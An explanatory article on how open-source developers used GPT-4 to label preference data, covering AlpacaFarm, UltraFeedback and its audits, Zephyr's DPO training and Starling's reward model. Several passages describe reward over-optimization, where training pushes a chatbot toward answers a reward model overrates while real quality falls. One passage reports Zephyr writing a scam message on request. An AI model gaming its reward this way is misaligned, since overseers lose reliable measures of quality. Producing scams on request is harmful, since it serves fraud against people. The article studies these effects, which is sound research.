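# How open-source developers used GPT-4 to label preference data: AlpacaFarm, UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Starling

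## The cost of human preferences and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Preference training teaches a language model which answers people prefer. A pretrained model only continues text, so to turn it into a chatbot, developers first train it to imitate good answers and then train it on comparisons, in which someone has read two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paid people to make these comparisons. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had little such data and could rarely afford to buy it. During 2023 they began asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to compare answers instead, and trained their models on its choices. AlpacaFarm, UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Starling established the practice.

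*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gathered 1,418,091 human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. The largest public collection the paper lists for comparison held about a million pairs, but these came from the StackExchange question-and-answer forums. Public comparisons of a chatbot's answers were much scarcer. Anthropic had released about 122,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. The paper lists the cost of human annotation among the obstacles to alignment research in the wider community.

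### How preference training works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI published the recipe that most others followed. It hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

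The pairs serve to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number r for any answer to a prompt. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score means nothing by itself.

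Ouyang and colleagues finished with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights toward answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that PPO maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer, and p₀ is the probability that the SFT model assigns to it. A larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model it started from.

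Best-of-n uses the reward model without further training the chatbot. The SFT model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one, so each reply takes roughly n times as much computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Zephyr later used, instead trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

These formulas don't require a human annotator. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already trained an Anthropic assistant on harmlessness labels from a language model, though they kept human labels for helpfulness.

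### Thirteen simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), from Stanford and the University of Toronto, built AlpacaFarm as a cheap test bench for this kind of research. In this simulator, a researcher develops a training method on labels from language models and pays for human labels only at the end. The group's stated aim was to find out which methods work, not to produce a good chatbot from simulated labels, and much of the design makes sense only given that aim.

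AlpacaFarm started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. It fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 of these. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions, and human and simulated annotators chose between them. Another 20,000 unlabeled instructions served as prompts for PPO.

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator is a pool of 13 prompts, five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in their worked examples, their output format and how many pairs they present at once. One GPT-4 prompt tells the model to prefer long answers, and another tells it to prefer short ones. AlpacaFarm also randomized the order of the two answers, because the models tended to favor whichever came first.

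For training labels, AlpacaFarm added a cruder kind of noise by flipping 25% of the verdicts. It did this by choosing verdicts at random for half of the pairs, since a random verdict matches the annotator's half the time. The random verdicts cost nothing, so this also halved the price of labeling.

The reason for spoiling a quarter of the labels on purpose is a failure called over-optimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured at OpenAI. A reward model is only an estimate of what people want. If training pushes a chatbot hard enough toward high scores, it ends up at answers that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while real quality falls. To trace the curve without buying endless human labels, Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for human taste and trained smaller ones on its choices.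 For best-of-n the true reward followed

R = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers lies from the old one. The reward climbs, peaks at d = a/(2b), and then declines.

More preference data raises the limit on the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that this gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Taken at face value, this rule implies that going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 12%.

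Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained on human labels. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, set to give the same verdict every time, win rates kept climbing. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO, which strongly contradicted the results with human labels. A researcher who relied on that simulator would optimize for too long and pick the wrong method. The group suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. A single human vote differed from the majority of human votes about 35% of the time. The corresponding figure was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt and 43% for the pool with flipped labels.

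AlpacaFarm then removed one source of variety at a time and found that the randomly flipped labels were the main cause of over-optimization. The pool of 13 simulated annotators showed no over-optimization without flipped labels, while flipped labels seemed to produce it even with one GPT-4 prompt. The researchers had also tried flipping 17.5% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest share they tested that produced the effect. Because they tuned the simulator to resemble human data on this point, the resemblance is weaker evidence for the simulator than a successful prediction would have been.

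### What the labels cost

The human labels came from 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, selected from 34 who were tested on 25 sample questions. At about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, the 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000. The simulated pool cost $6 per 1,000 for training, with the noise, so the same 10,000 pairs cost $60. For evaluation, without the noise, it cost $12 per 1,000. Evaluation is a recurring cost. Judging one model on the 805 test instructions cost $242 with people and would cost a little under $10 with the simulated pool.

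Commercial preference data costs much more than crowdwork. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the market as of 2026, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The slides for Lambert's *Lecture 8* give the same figure for a "typical" contract. Lambert commissioned human data while on a team at the AI company Hugging Face, so the figure is a buyer's estimate, not a published price. Default contract terms also often forbid the buyer to release the data, which an open project needs to do.

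Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 10,000 pairs costs from $10,000 to over $100,000 with people and under $100 with a model. Human labels cost 50 times as much as model labels in AlpacaFarm and now cost at least 100 times as much.

### How closely the simulated labels matched human ones

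Dubois and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of three people. The pool of simulated annotators, without the added label flips, agreed with the majority on 65% of pairs. A person outside the vote agreed on 66%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt on 68%. All of these figures are low, since guessing would give 50%. Both answers in a pair came from the same small model, and some pairs differed only in punctuation.

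Touvron and colleagues got a less favorable result with GPT-4. They asked it to pick the better answer in comparisons that Meta's annotators had already labeled, and on helpfulness it matched the annotators' choices 58.6% of the time. A reward model trained largely on Meta's own data matched them 63.2% of the time. The GPT-4 prompt in that test was a one-line question, while AlpacaFarm's prompts included guidelines and worked examples, so prompting may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

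AlpacaFarm's simulator is meant for comparing methods, so the main question is whether simulated and human labels rank the methods in the same order. AlpacaFarm trained and judged each method with simulated labels, then did the same with human labels. It ranked the methods by win rate against Davinci003, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to Davinci003's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation, a measure of agreement between rank orders, of 0.98.

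Easy comparisons account for some of that agreement. The ranking included systems that the group had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, and almost any annotator would rank GPT-4 higher. Among the six methods trained in the study, the correlation was 0.94, because the human and simulated rankings differed in the order of one neighboring pair. People preferred SFT on 10,000 examples to SFT on 52,000, while the simulated annotators preferred the model trained on more data.

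Simulated and human win rates matched less closely than the rankings did. GPT-4 beat Davinci003 on 79% of prompts according to the simulated annotators and on 70% according to people. AlpacaFarm reports that simulated annotators tend to favor text from their own underlying model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Human labels against GPT-4's labels

Open developers wanted to know whether a model trained on simulated labels would please people, a more practical question than the one AlpacaFarm was built to answer. Dubois and colleagues tested this too, by having crowdworkers judge every finished model against Davinci003.

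| Training method | Source of the labels | Human-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT alone | No preference labels | 44% |
| PPO | Pool of 13, with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate six points above SFT, compared with eleven points for human labels. Labels from the noisy simulator, which was built to resemble people most closely, produced no gain. On 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the five-point lead of human labels over GPT-4's is probably real but not certain, and the one-point gap between SFT and the noisy simulator could easily be chance. SFT itself produced a larger gain than any of the preference labels, raising the raw LLaMA model's win rate from 7% to 44%.

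The faithful simulator gave a poor result because flipping labels halves the strength of every preference, though it leaves the direction intact. If annotators would choose A over B 90% of the time, the flipped data shows 70%, and a 65% preference shrinks to 57.5%. For close calls, each pair then carries roughly a quarter as much information. A reward model fitted to such pairs contains more error, and PPO trains the chatbot to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues show how large the loss can be even in the mildest case, where the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Only half of any gain in the score is then real. Noise of that kind shrinks the gain without reversing it, so quality declines only if the reward model has some further flaw. A simulator for testing training methods should reproduce these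 losses, because researchers will meet them again with human data, but someone who wants a good chatbot should avoid them.

Consistency cannot fully explain the results, however, since human labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's and still trained the best model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Random disagreement among people averages out over thousands of pairs, but a systematic difference in taste remains. The majority choice of one of the group's best GPT-4 annotators differed from the human majority on about a third of the pairs. Because people also judged the finished models, the evaluation favored human labels.

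### Limits of the study

Human and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, choosing them 62% and 64% of the time respectively. PPO training on human labels then lengthened the model's answers, from an average of 278 characters after SFT to 683 after 40 PPO steps. Longer answers don't always win, since the raw LLaMA model averaged 950 characters and won 6.5% of its comparisons, but length can still distort a result. Crowdworkers gave the PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% against 53%, but ChatGPT had instructions to stay under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, on a closely related test with a simulated judge, ChatGPT won 89% and the PPO model 44%.

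Longer answers also left more room for made-up details. When asked who made Berlin, the model trained on simulated labels gave a detailed history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether preference training had improved accuracy or knowledge.

The instructions were simple and single-turn, and every model the group trained began as LLaMA 7B. Training settings also did not carry over from simulation to human data. The penalty β that worked for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The approach also assumes an annotator much stronger than the model in training. That assumption fails for a company building the most capable model of its day, but it held for open developers in 2023, whose 7B models were far weaker than GPT-4. They could skip the simulation and use GPT-4 as a teacher.

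### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Later projects were measured mainly on two tests with GPT-4 as the judge. One of them, AlpacaEval, grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses the same 805 instructions, drawn from five public collections. In its original form, it reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to Davinci003's. Dubois and colleagues had checked the instructions against 200 real requests that visitors typed into a public Alpaca demo, and simulated win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (r² = 0.97).

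Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions with follow-ups, in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the result is the average over all turns, according to *GATEAU* (2024), a later paper that used the test. To check GPT-4's judgments, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences roughly 80% of the time and that people agreed with one another at about the same rate. This is far above AlpacaFarm's 65%, probably because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so fewer of the pairs were close. The survey also lists faults that later work found in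 model judges, including a bias toward answers in a certain position or format. When GPT-4 has also labeled the training data, its biases affect both the training and the score, and neither test can distinguish a better answer from one that only fits those biases.

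## UltraFeedback: how the dataset was built and what audits found in it

AlpacaFarm's preference pairs all came from one small model answering simple instructions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, wanted data for training good chatbots, not for comparing training methods, so they needed more prompts on more subjects and answers that differed more in quality. The group, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had GPT-4 annotate about 256,000 answers. The group first released the dataset in late September 2023, and Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr in October.

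### One prompt through the pipeline

UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts come from six datasets. FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, contributed about 21,000. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, supplied about 20,000, including one that asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Another 10,000 each came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that ChatGPT generated, and Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had rewritten to make them harder. The remaining 3,000 or so are trick questions from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

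For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool held GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, ten chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA models and four other open models. The vitamin D question went to Falcon-40B, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B, an open chatbot from the Tsinghua group. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty or ending with a confidence percentage.

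The pool included several sizes of each chatbot family so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. Chatbots from one family tend to write alike, and if the good answers all shared a style, a model trained on the labels could learn the style instead of the quality.

GPT-4 then graded the four answers side by side, separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. The prompt for each aspect defined each score from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 had to write a rationale for each score it gave. On instruction-following, it gave Falcon's two-sentence answer to the vitamin D question a 3 for lack of detail. It gave its own answer a 4 for a milder case of the same fault, and gave 5s to the two longest answers, which came from Llama 2 and UltraLM.

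In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique of it in the role of a teacher, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Every answer therefore has both an average of its aspect scores and an overall score from the critique.

Four answers form six pairs. In the vitamin D example, the instruction-following scores rank the answers in five pairs, and the sixth is a tie because both answers scored 5. Averaging the scores across the four aspects breaks some ties, and the full dataset yields 340,025 of a possible 383,802 pairs.

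### What the labels could do

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, starting from Llama 2 13B. Training minimized

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

where y₁ is the chosen answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If m is zero, σ gives the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The margin m, which is at most 1, grows with the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. It pushes the reward model to separate a 5 from a 2 more widely than a 5 from a 4, so the size of GPT-4's preference counts as well as its direction.

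The group tested UltraRM on four datasets of human preferences, one of which infers preferences from votes in online forums. A version trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that people preferred 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for Ziya, the best earlier open model with results on all four. Adding human-labeled data raised the average to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain was on the three datasets that shared sources with the added data. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, accuracy only rose from 65.1% to 65.2%.

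UltraRM also improved a chatbot's answers. A single answer from UltraLM-13B beat Davinci003's on AlpacaEval 76.5% of the time. With best-of-n sampling, in which UltraRM picked the best of several answers, the win rate rose to 84.6% with two answers and 91.5% with 16. PPO training against UltraRM raised UltraLM's average win rate on three tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The gain was six points on AlpacaEval and, against ChatGPT, 18 on a set of Evol-Instruct prompts and 27 on a set of UltraChat prompts. AlpacaEval left less room for improvement, since UltraLM already won 81% of the time, but Evol-Instruct and UltraChat had also supplied a third of the training prompts. The average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%, so PPO mostly changed how UltraLM answered and added little to its knowledge.

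### Agreement with people

To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of the three tests. The students could declare a tie, so random judgments would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Any two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. These figures look similar to AlpacaFarm's but are not directly comparable, because AlpacaFarm's annotators could not declare a tie.

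These averages combine tests with very different results. The group compared verdicts on the 266 test pairs where a majority of the students agreed, and added Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as another judge. The figures are win rates for UltraLM after PPO.

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
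| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average win rate is only three points from the human one because its win rate was higher than the human one on UltraChat and lower on Evol-Instruct, and these differences mostly cancel. Each test contributed fewer than 100 pairs, so each win rate has a standard error of about five points and the exact gaps are uncertain. People also declared more ties than GPT-4, but that can't explain the pattern, since GPT-4 recorded more losses than people did on Evol-Instruct (34% against 14%) and fewer on UltraChat (22% against 34%).

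Some of GPT-4's harsh verdicts on UltraLM were probably mistakes. An expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, and the win rate based on those answers was close to the one from the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had counted too many losses for UltraLM on these questions.

The UltraChat result is more worrying for anyone who trains on GPT-4's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's largest gain, 27 points, came on the test where people liked the trained model least. People still preferred the model to ChatGPT more often than the reverse, 46% to 34%. But because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, some of the gain may only reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Using a different language model as the judge would not have revealed the problem, because Claude rated the trained model even more favorably than GPT-4 did.

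### Binarization and the Argilla audit

DPO needs one chosen and one rejected answer, so a developer using it with UltraFeedback must first turn the four scored answers to each prompt into a pair, a step called binarization. For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than using the lowest-scoring answer, to get more varied pairs and a harder training task. Their method keeps one of the six possible pairs and drops the scores.

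In late 2023 Argilla, a company that made data-labeling software, sorted the binarized data by score and read the top answers. Some had an overall score of 10 but a harshly critical critique. Argilla found hundreds of these, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers, and identified about 2,000 answers that might be affected. It then rebuilt the pairs by choosing the answer with the highest average over the four aspects, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs.

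The faulty 10s explain little of that change. Even if each of the 2,000 cases belonged to a different prompt, they would affect only 3% of prompts. In most of the changed pairs, GPT-4's two ratings must have had different top answers, or one must have had a tie for first place. A random pick from four answers would match 25% of the time, so a 50% match is better than chance but low for two ratings by the same annotator. The top answers to many prompts were probably so similar in quality that the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

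Hugging Face and Argilla also disagree about which score Zephyr used. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the "highest mean score", while Argilla states that Zephyr used the overall score from the critiques. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the binarized dataset as using the highest overall score. Argilla's account is more likely, because Argilla found the faulty 10s in Zephyr's own training data, and switching to the aspect averages would not have changed half of the chosen answers if Zephyr had already used them. According to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1* model card, Hugging Face's team responded to the report by running an extra experiment to validate the new binarization.

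Argilla trained a model called Notus on the rebuilt pairs, using the same starting model and recipe as Zephyr. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, Notus scored 91.42%, Zephyr 90.60% and Claude 2 91.36%, and Argilla announced that Notus had surpassed both. Its lead was about seven of the 805 prompts over Zephyr and half a prompt over Claude 2. Tunstall and colleagues give a standard error of 1.03 percentage points for Zephyr's score, so either lead could easily be due to chance.

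The two sets of labels could still have differed in quality despite the near-tie. AlpacaEval had little room left at the top, where GPT-4 scored about 95%. The comparison was also a weaker test of the labels than it seems, because the rejected answer is drawn at random from the three that weren't chosen. Half of the chosen answers differ between the two ratings. Suppose that in each of those cases Zephyr's choice was second-best by the aspect averages. It would still beat two of the three answers that could be drawn as rejected, so about five in six of all Zephyr's pairs would have the same preferred answer under either rating.

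Argilla left open which rating would work better once the data were clean. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested both on a cleaned version by training Tülu 2 13B, an open chatbot, with DPO. Its average score over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill, rose from 56.8 before preference training to 61.0 with the aspect averages and 60.3 with the overall scores, so the choice of rating mattered much less than using the dataset at all. Cui and colleagues had found a similar difference with UltraRM, whose average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.9% when they replaced the aspect scores with overall scores. They suggested that judging one aspect at a time is more precise, and that seeing all four answers together keeps GPT-4's standards consistent. If the data they used contained the faulty 10s, those would also have made the overall scores less reliable.

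### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback also contained questions from TruthfulQA, as researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed. Ivison and colleagues counted 811. TruthfulQA was a test on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where developers compared their models, and both Zephyr and Notus had reported scores on it. Argilla acknowledged that those scores were probably inaccurate and promised to remove the questions from future releases.

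Cui and colleagues deliberately included TruthfulQA as a source of prompts about truthfulness. They searched for any run of 13 words shared with AlpacaEval or the Evol-Instruct and UltraChat test sets, and removed 48 samples. They did not thoroughly check for overlap with other tests, and advised anyone using the dataset to compare it with their own test sets.

The leak makes the reported scores unreliable, but it may not have raised them much. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu on UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, its TruthfulQA score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on the TruthfulQA questions alone lowered the score slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7, though 811 prompts may be too few to have much effect. Their test had the model write its own answers, while the leaderboard used multiple choice, so the result may not fully apply to Zephyr and Notus.

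### What a single verdict hides

Later audits checked the labels with separate reward models. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score both answers in every pair of five open preference datasets. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, the scores matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches may come from nearly identical answers, where any choice is arbitrary. The researchers then combined the five datasets, kept pairs whose labels the reward model confirmed, and filtered by prompt quality and type of task. Models trained on the result outperformed those trained on the best single dataset, which was larger, but filtering by reward alone was not enough to achieve this.

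A disagreement between a reward model and a label is not necessarily an error, however, because the two may reflect different criteria. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, tested this on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. The first, Skywork-Reward-V2, was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its agreement is not just a copy of GPT-4's verdicts. A scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033).

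The study interprets this as a sign that the labels encode one particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. That is plausible, but 45.2% is close to chance, which fits better with labels that carry almost no information about safety than with labels that consistently favor less safe responses. Safety was not one of the four aspects GPT-4 rated, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about it. A safety score may also mean very little for a random pair of responses about vitamins or Python code. A better test would use only prompts where a helpful answer could do harm.

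Developers have to make tradeoffs even among the four aspects that GPT-4 scored. Suppose one answer gets 5 for instruction-following and helpfulness but 3 for truthfulness and honesty, and another gets the reverse. Both average 4. A developer who gives truthfulness slightly more weight will choose the second answer, and one who gives helpfulness more weight will choose the first. Either way, the finished pair records only which answer won, and DPO treats it the same as a pair in which one answer was better in every respect. Developers can rebuild the pairs with different weights because the original dataset keeps the separate scores, but they would need new labels to account for safety, which GPT-4 did not score.

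## Zephyr and Starling: two models trained on GPT-4's preferences

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face wanted to make Zephyr-7B a good small chatbot without collecting any human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best pretrained model of its size, and took all their training data from other language models. Starling-7B, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley released in November 2023, also learned from GPT-4's preferences, but through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

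### Zephyr's two training stages

Zephyr's first training stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. A model trained on the whole set made capitalization errors and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered the dialogues for helpfulness, which left about 200,000.

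The second stage trained the SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO, using one preference pair per prompt. Tunstall and colleagues call this distilled DPO (dDPO) because the preferences come from a teacher model. Neither stage required new answers or labels, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO. For any reward r, the chatbot that does best on this objective gives each answer the probability

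p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the SFT model's probability and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( p\*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

A chatbot's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and since both answers in a pair share a prompt, the Z terms cancel. DPO can then fit the chatbot directly to the annotator's choices by minimizing

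−log σ( β · [ log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer ] )

An answer's log-ratio is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the SFT model. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as probable as before) and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1 (about 0.37 times as probable). With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574 and the loss is about 0.554. The size of the next update is proportional to 1 − 0.574, so a pair affects training less as its margin grows.

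Because only the gap between the log-ratios matters, the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as happened with Zephyr. In the training log on Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *zephyr-7b-beta*, the average log-probability of the chosen answers in pairs held out of training fell from about −254 to −299. That of the rejected answers fell further, from about −257 to −340.

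### Zephyr against Llama 2 Chat

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model with ten times as many parameters that Meta had trained on human feedback. Llama 2 Chat did better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 92.66% to Zephyr's 90.60%, though that gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

The MT-Bench result that made Zephyr famous is poor evidence that GPT-4's feedback works better than people's, because Zephyr and Llama 2 also differ in their pretraining and SFT data. Mistral AI's own chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.84. Zephyr scored 6.64 after SFT alone, so it was already close to Llama 2's score before it was trained on preference data. WizardLM 70B, which was trained only to imitate a teacher model's answers, scored 7.71.

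Model size still mattered for knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Zephyr scored 61.4% and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 69.8%. Zephyr was also weak at coding and math, and solved only 12.7% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Even an example that Tunstall and colleagues picked to show its progress contains an error. In the example, a startup spends $8,000 in its first year and then half as much each year as the year before. The SFT model put the two-year total at $16,000, while Zephyr correctly answered $12,000. Asked about the third year, Zephyr correctly gave $2,000, but then said the three-year total was also $12,000, when it should have been $14,000.

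Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr only to be helpful and left safety for future work. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Hugging Face reports that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets raised the MT-Bench score but made the model likely to produce problematic text on request. This would not have lowered scores much on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, since both mainly test helpfulness.

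### What each stage contributed

Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four different ways to separate the effects of the stages.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| dDPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of dDPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

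Without SFT, the model never learned the format of a conversation. In one example, it answered a riddle correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

One pass through the pairs with dDPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. The gain on AlpacaEval was 0.42 percentage points, or about three of the 805 prompts, which is well within the standard error of 1.2 points.

In Tunstall and colleagues' figures, SFT on the top-rated answers lowered the AlpacaEval score by seven points, nearly four standard errors, though they write that it made no difference. The same data helped the model when used as comparisons. One possible reason is that the top answer was only the best of four, and sometimes all four came from weak models. SFT trains the model to copy that answer, while DPO uses only the fact that it was rated higher than another.

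The released Zephyr had three epochs of dDPO, and most of its gain on AlpacaEval, from 86.07% to 90.60%, came after the first, even though the model was by then memorizing its training pairs. According to Hugging Face's log, the training loss fell from about 0.5 in the first epoch to about 0.01 in the third, while the loss on held-out pairs rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Zephyr picked GPT-4's preferred answer in roughly 80% of the held-out pairs after one epoch and after three, so the later epochs made it no better at predicting GPT-4's choices. But the average margin between the two answers grew from 1.4 to 3.8. The later epochs strengthened the preferences Zephyr had already learned, and GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, scored the resulting answers higher.

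### Starling's rankings and reward model

In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, a chatbot that another group had fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. They built a new preference dataset called Nectar. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes it as 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, from models including GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt. Each ranking contains 21 pairs (7 × 6 / 2), so the dataset has about 3.8 million pairs, eleven times as many as UltraFeedback.

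*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes such ranked lists as a richer training signal than simple pairs. Counting the pairs in a ranking overstates the difference, because they depend on one another. If GPT-4 puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Seven answers have 5,040 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most as much information as 12.3 independent either-or choices.

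GPT-4 also tended to give the top ranks to the answers it saw first and second. The Decoder reports that the Berkeley group developed its own method to counter this bias. The bias is harder to remove from a ranking of seven answers than from a comparison of two, where an annotator can read the pair in both orders. Shuffling the answers keeps the bias from favoring any one model but leaves errors in individual rankings.

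The reward model started as Llama 2 7B Chat, and Zhu and colleagues trained it on whole rankings instead of separate pairs. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the standard formula for the probability of a ranking multiplies one term for each position i:

exp(rᵢ) / ( exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r₇) )

The formula treats the annotator as picking the best of seven answers, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

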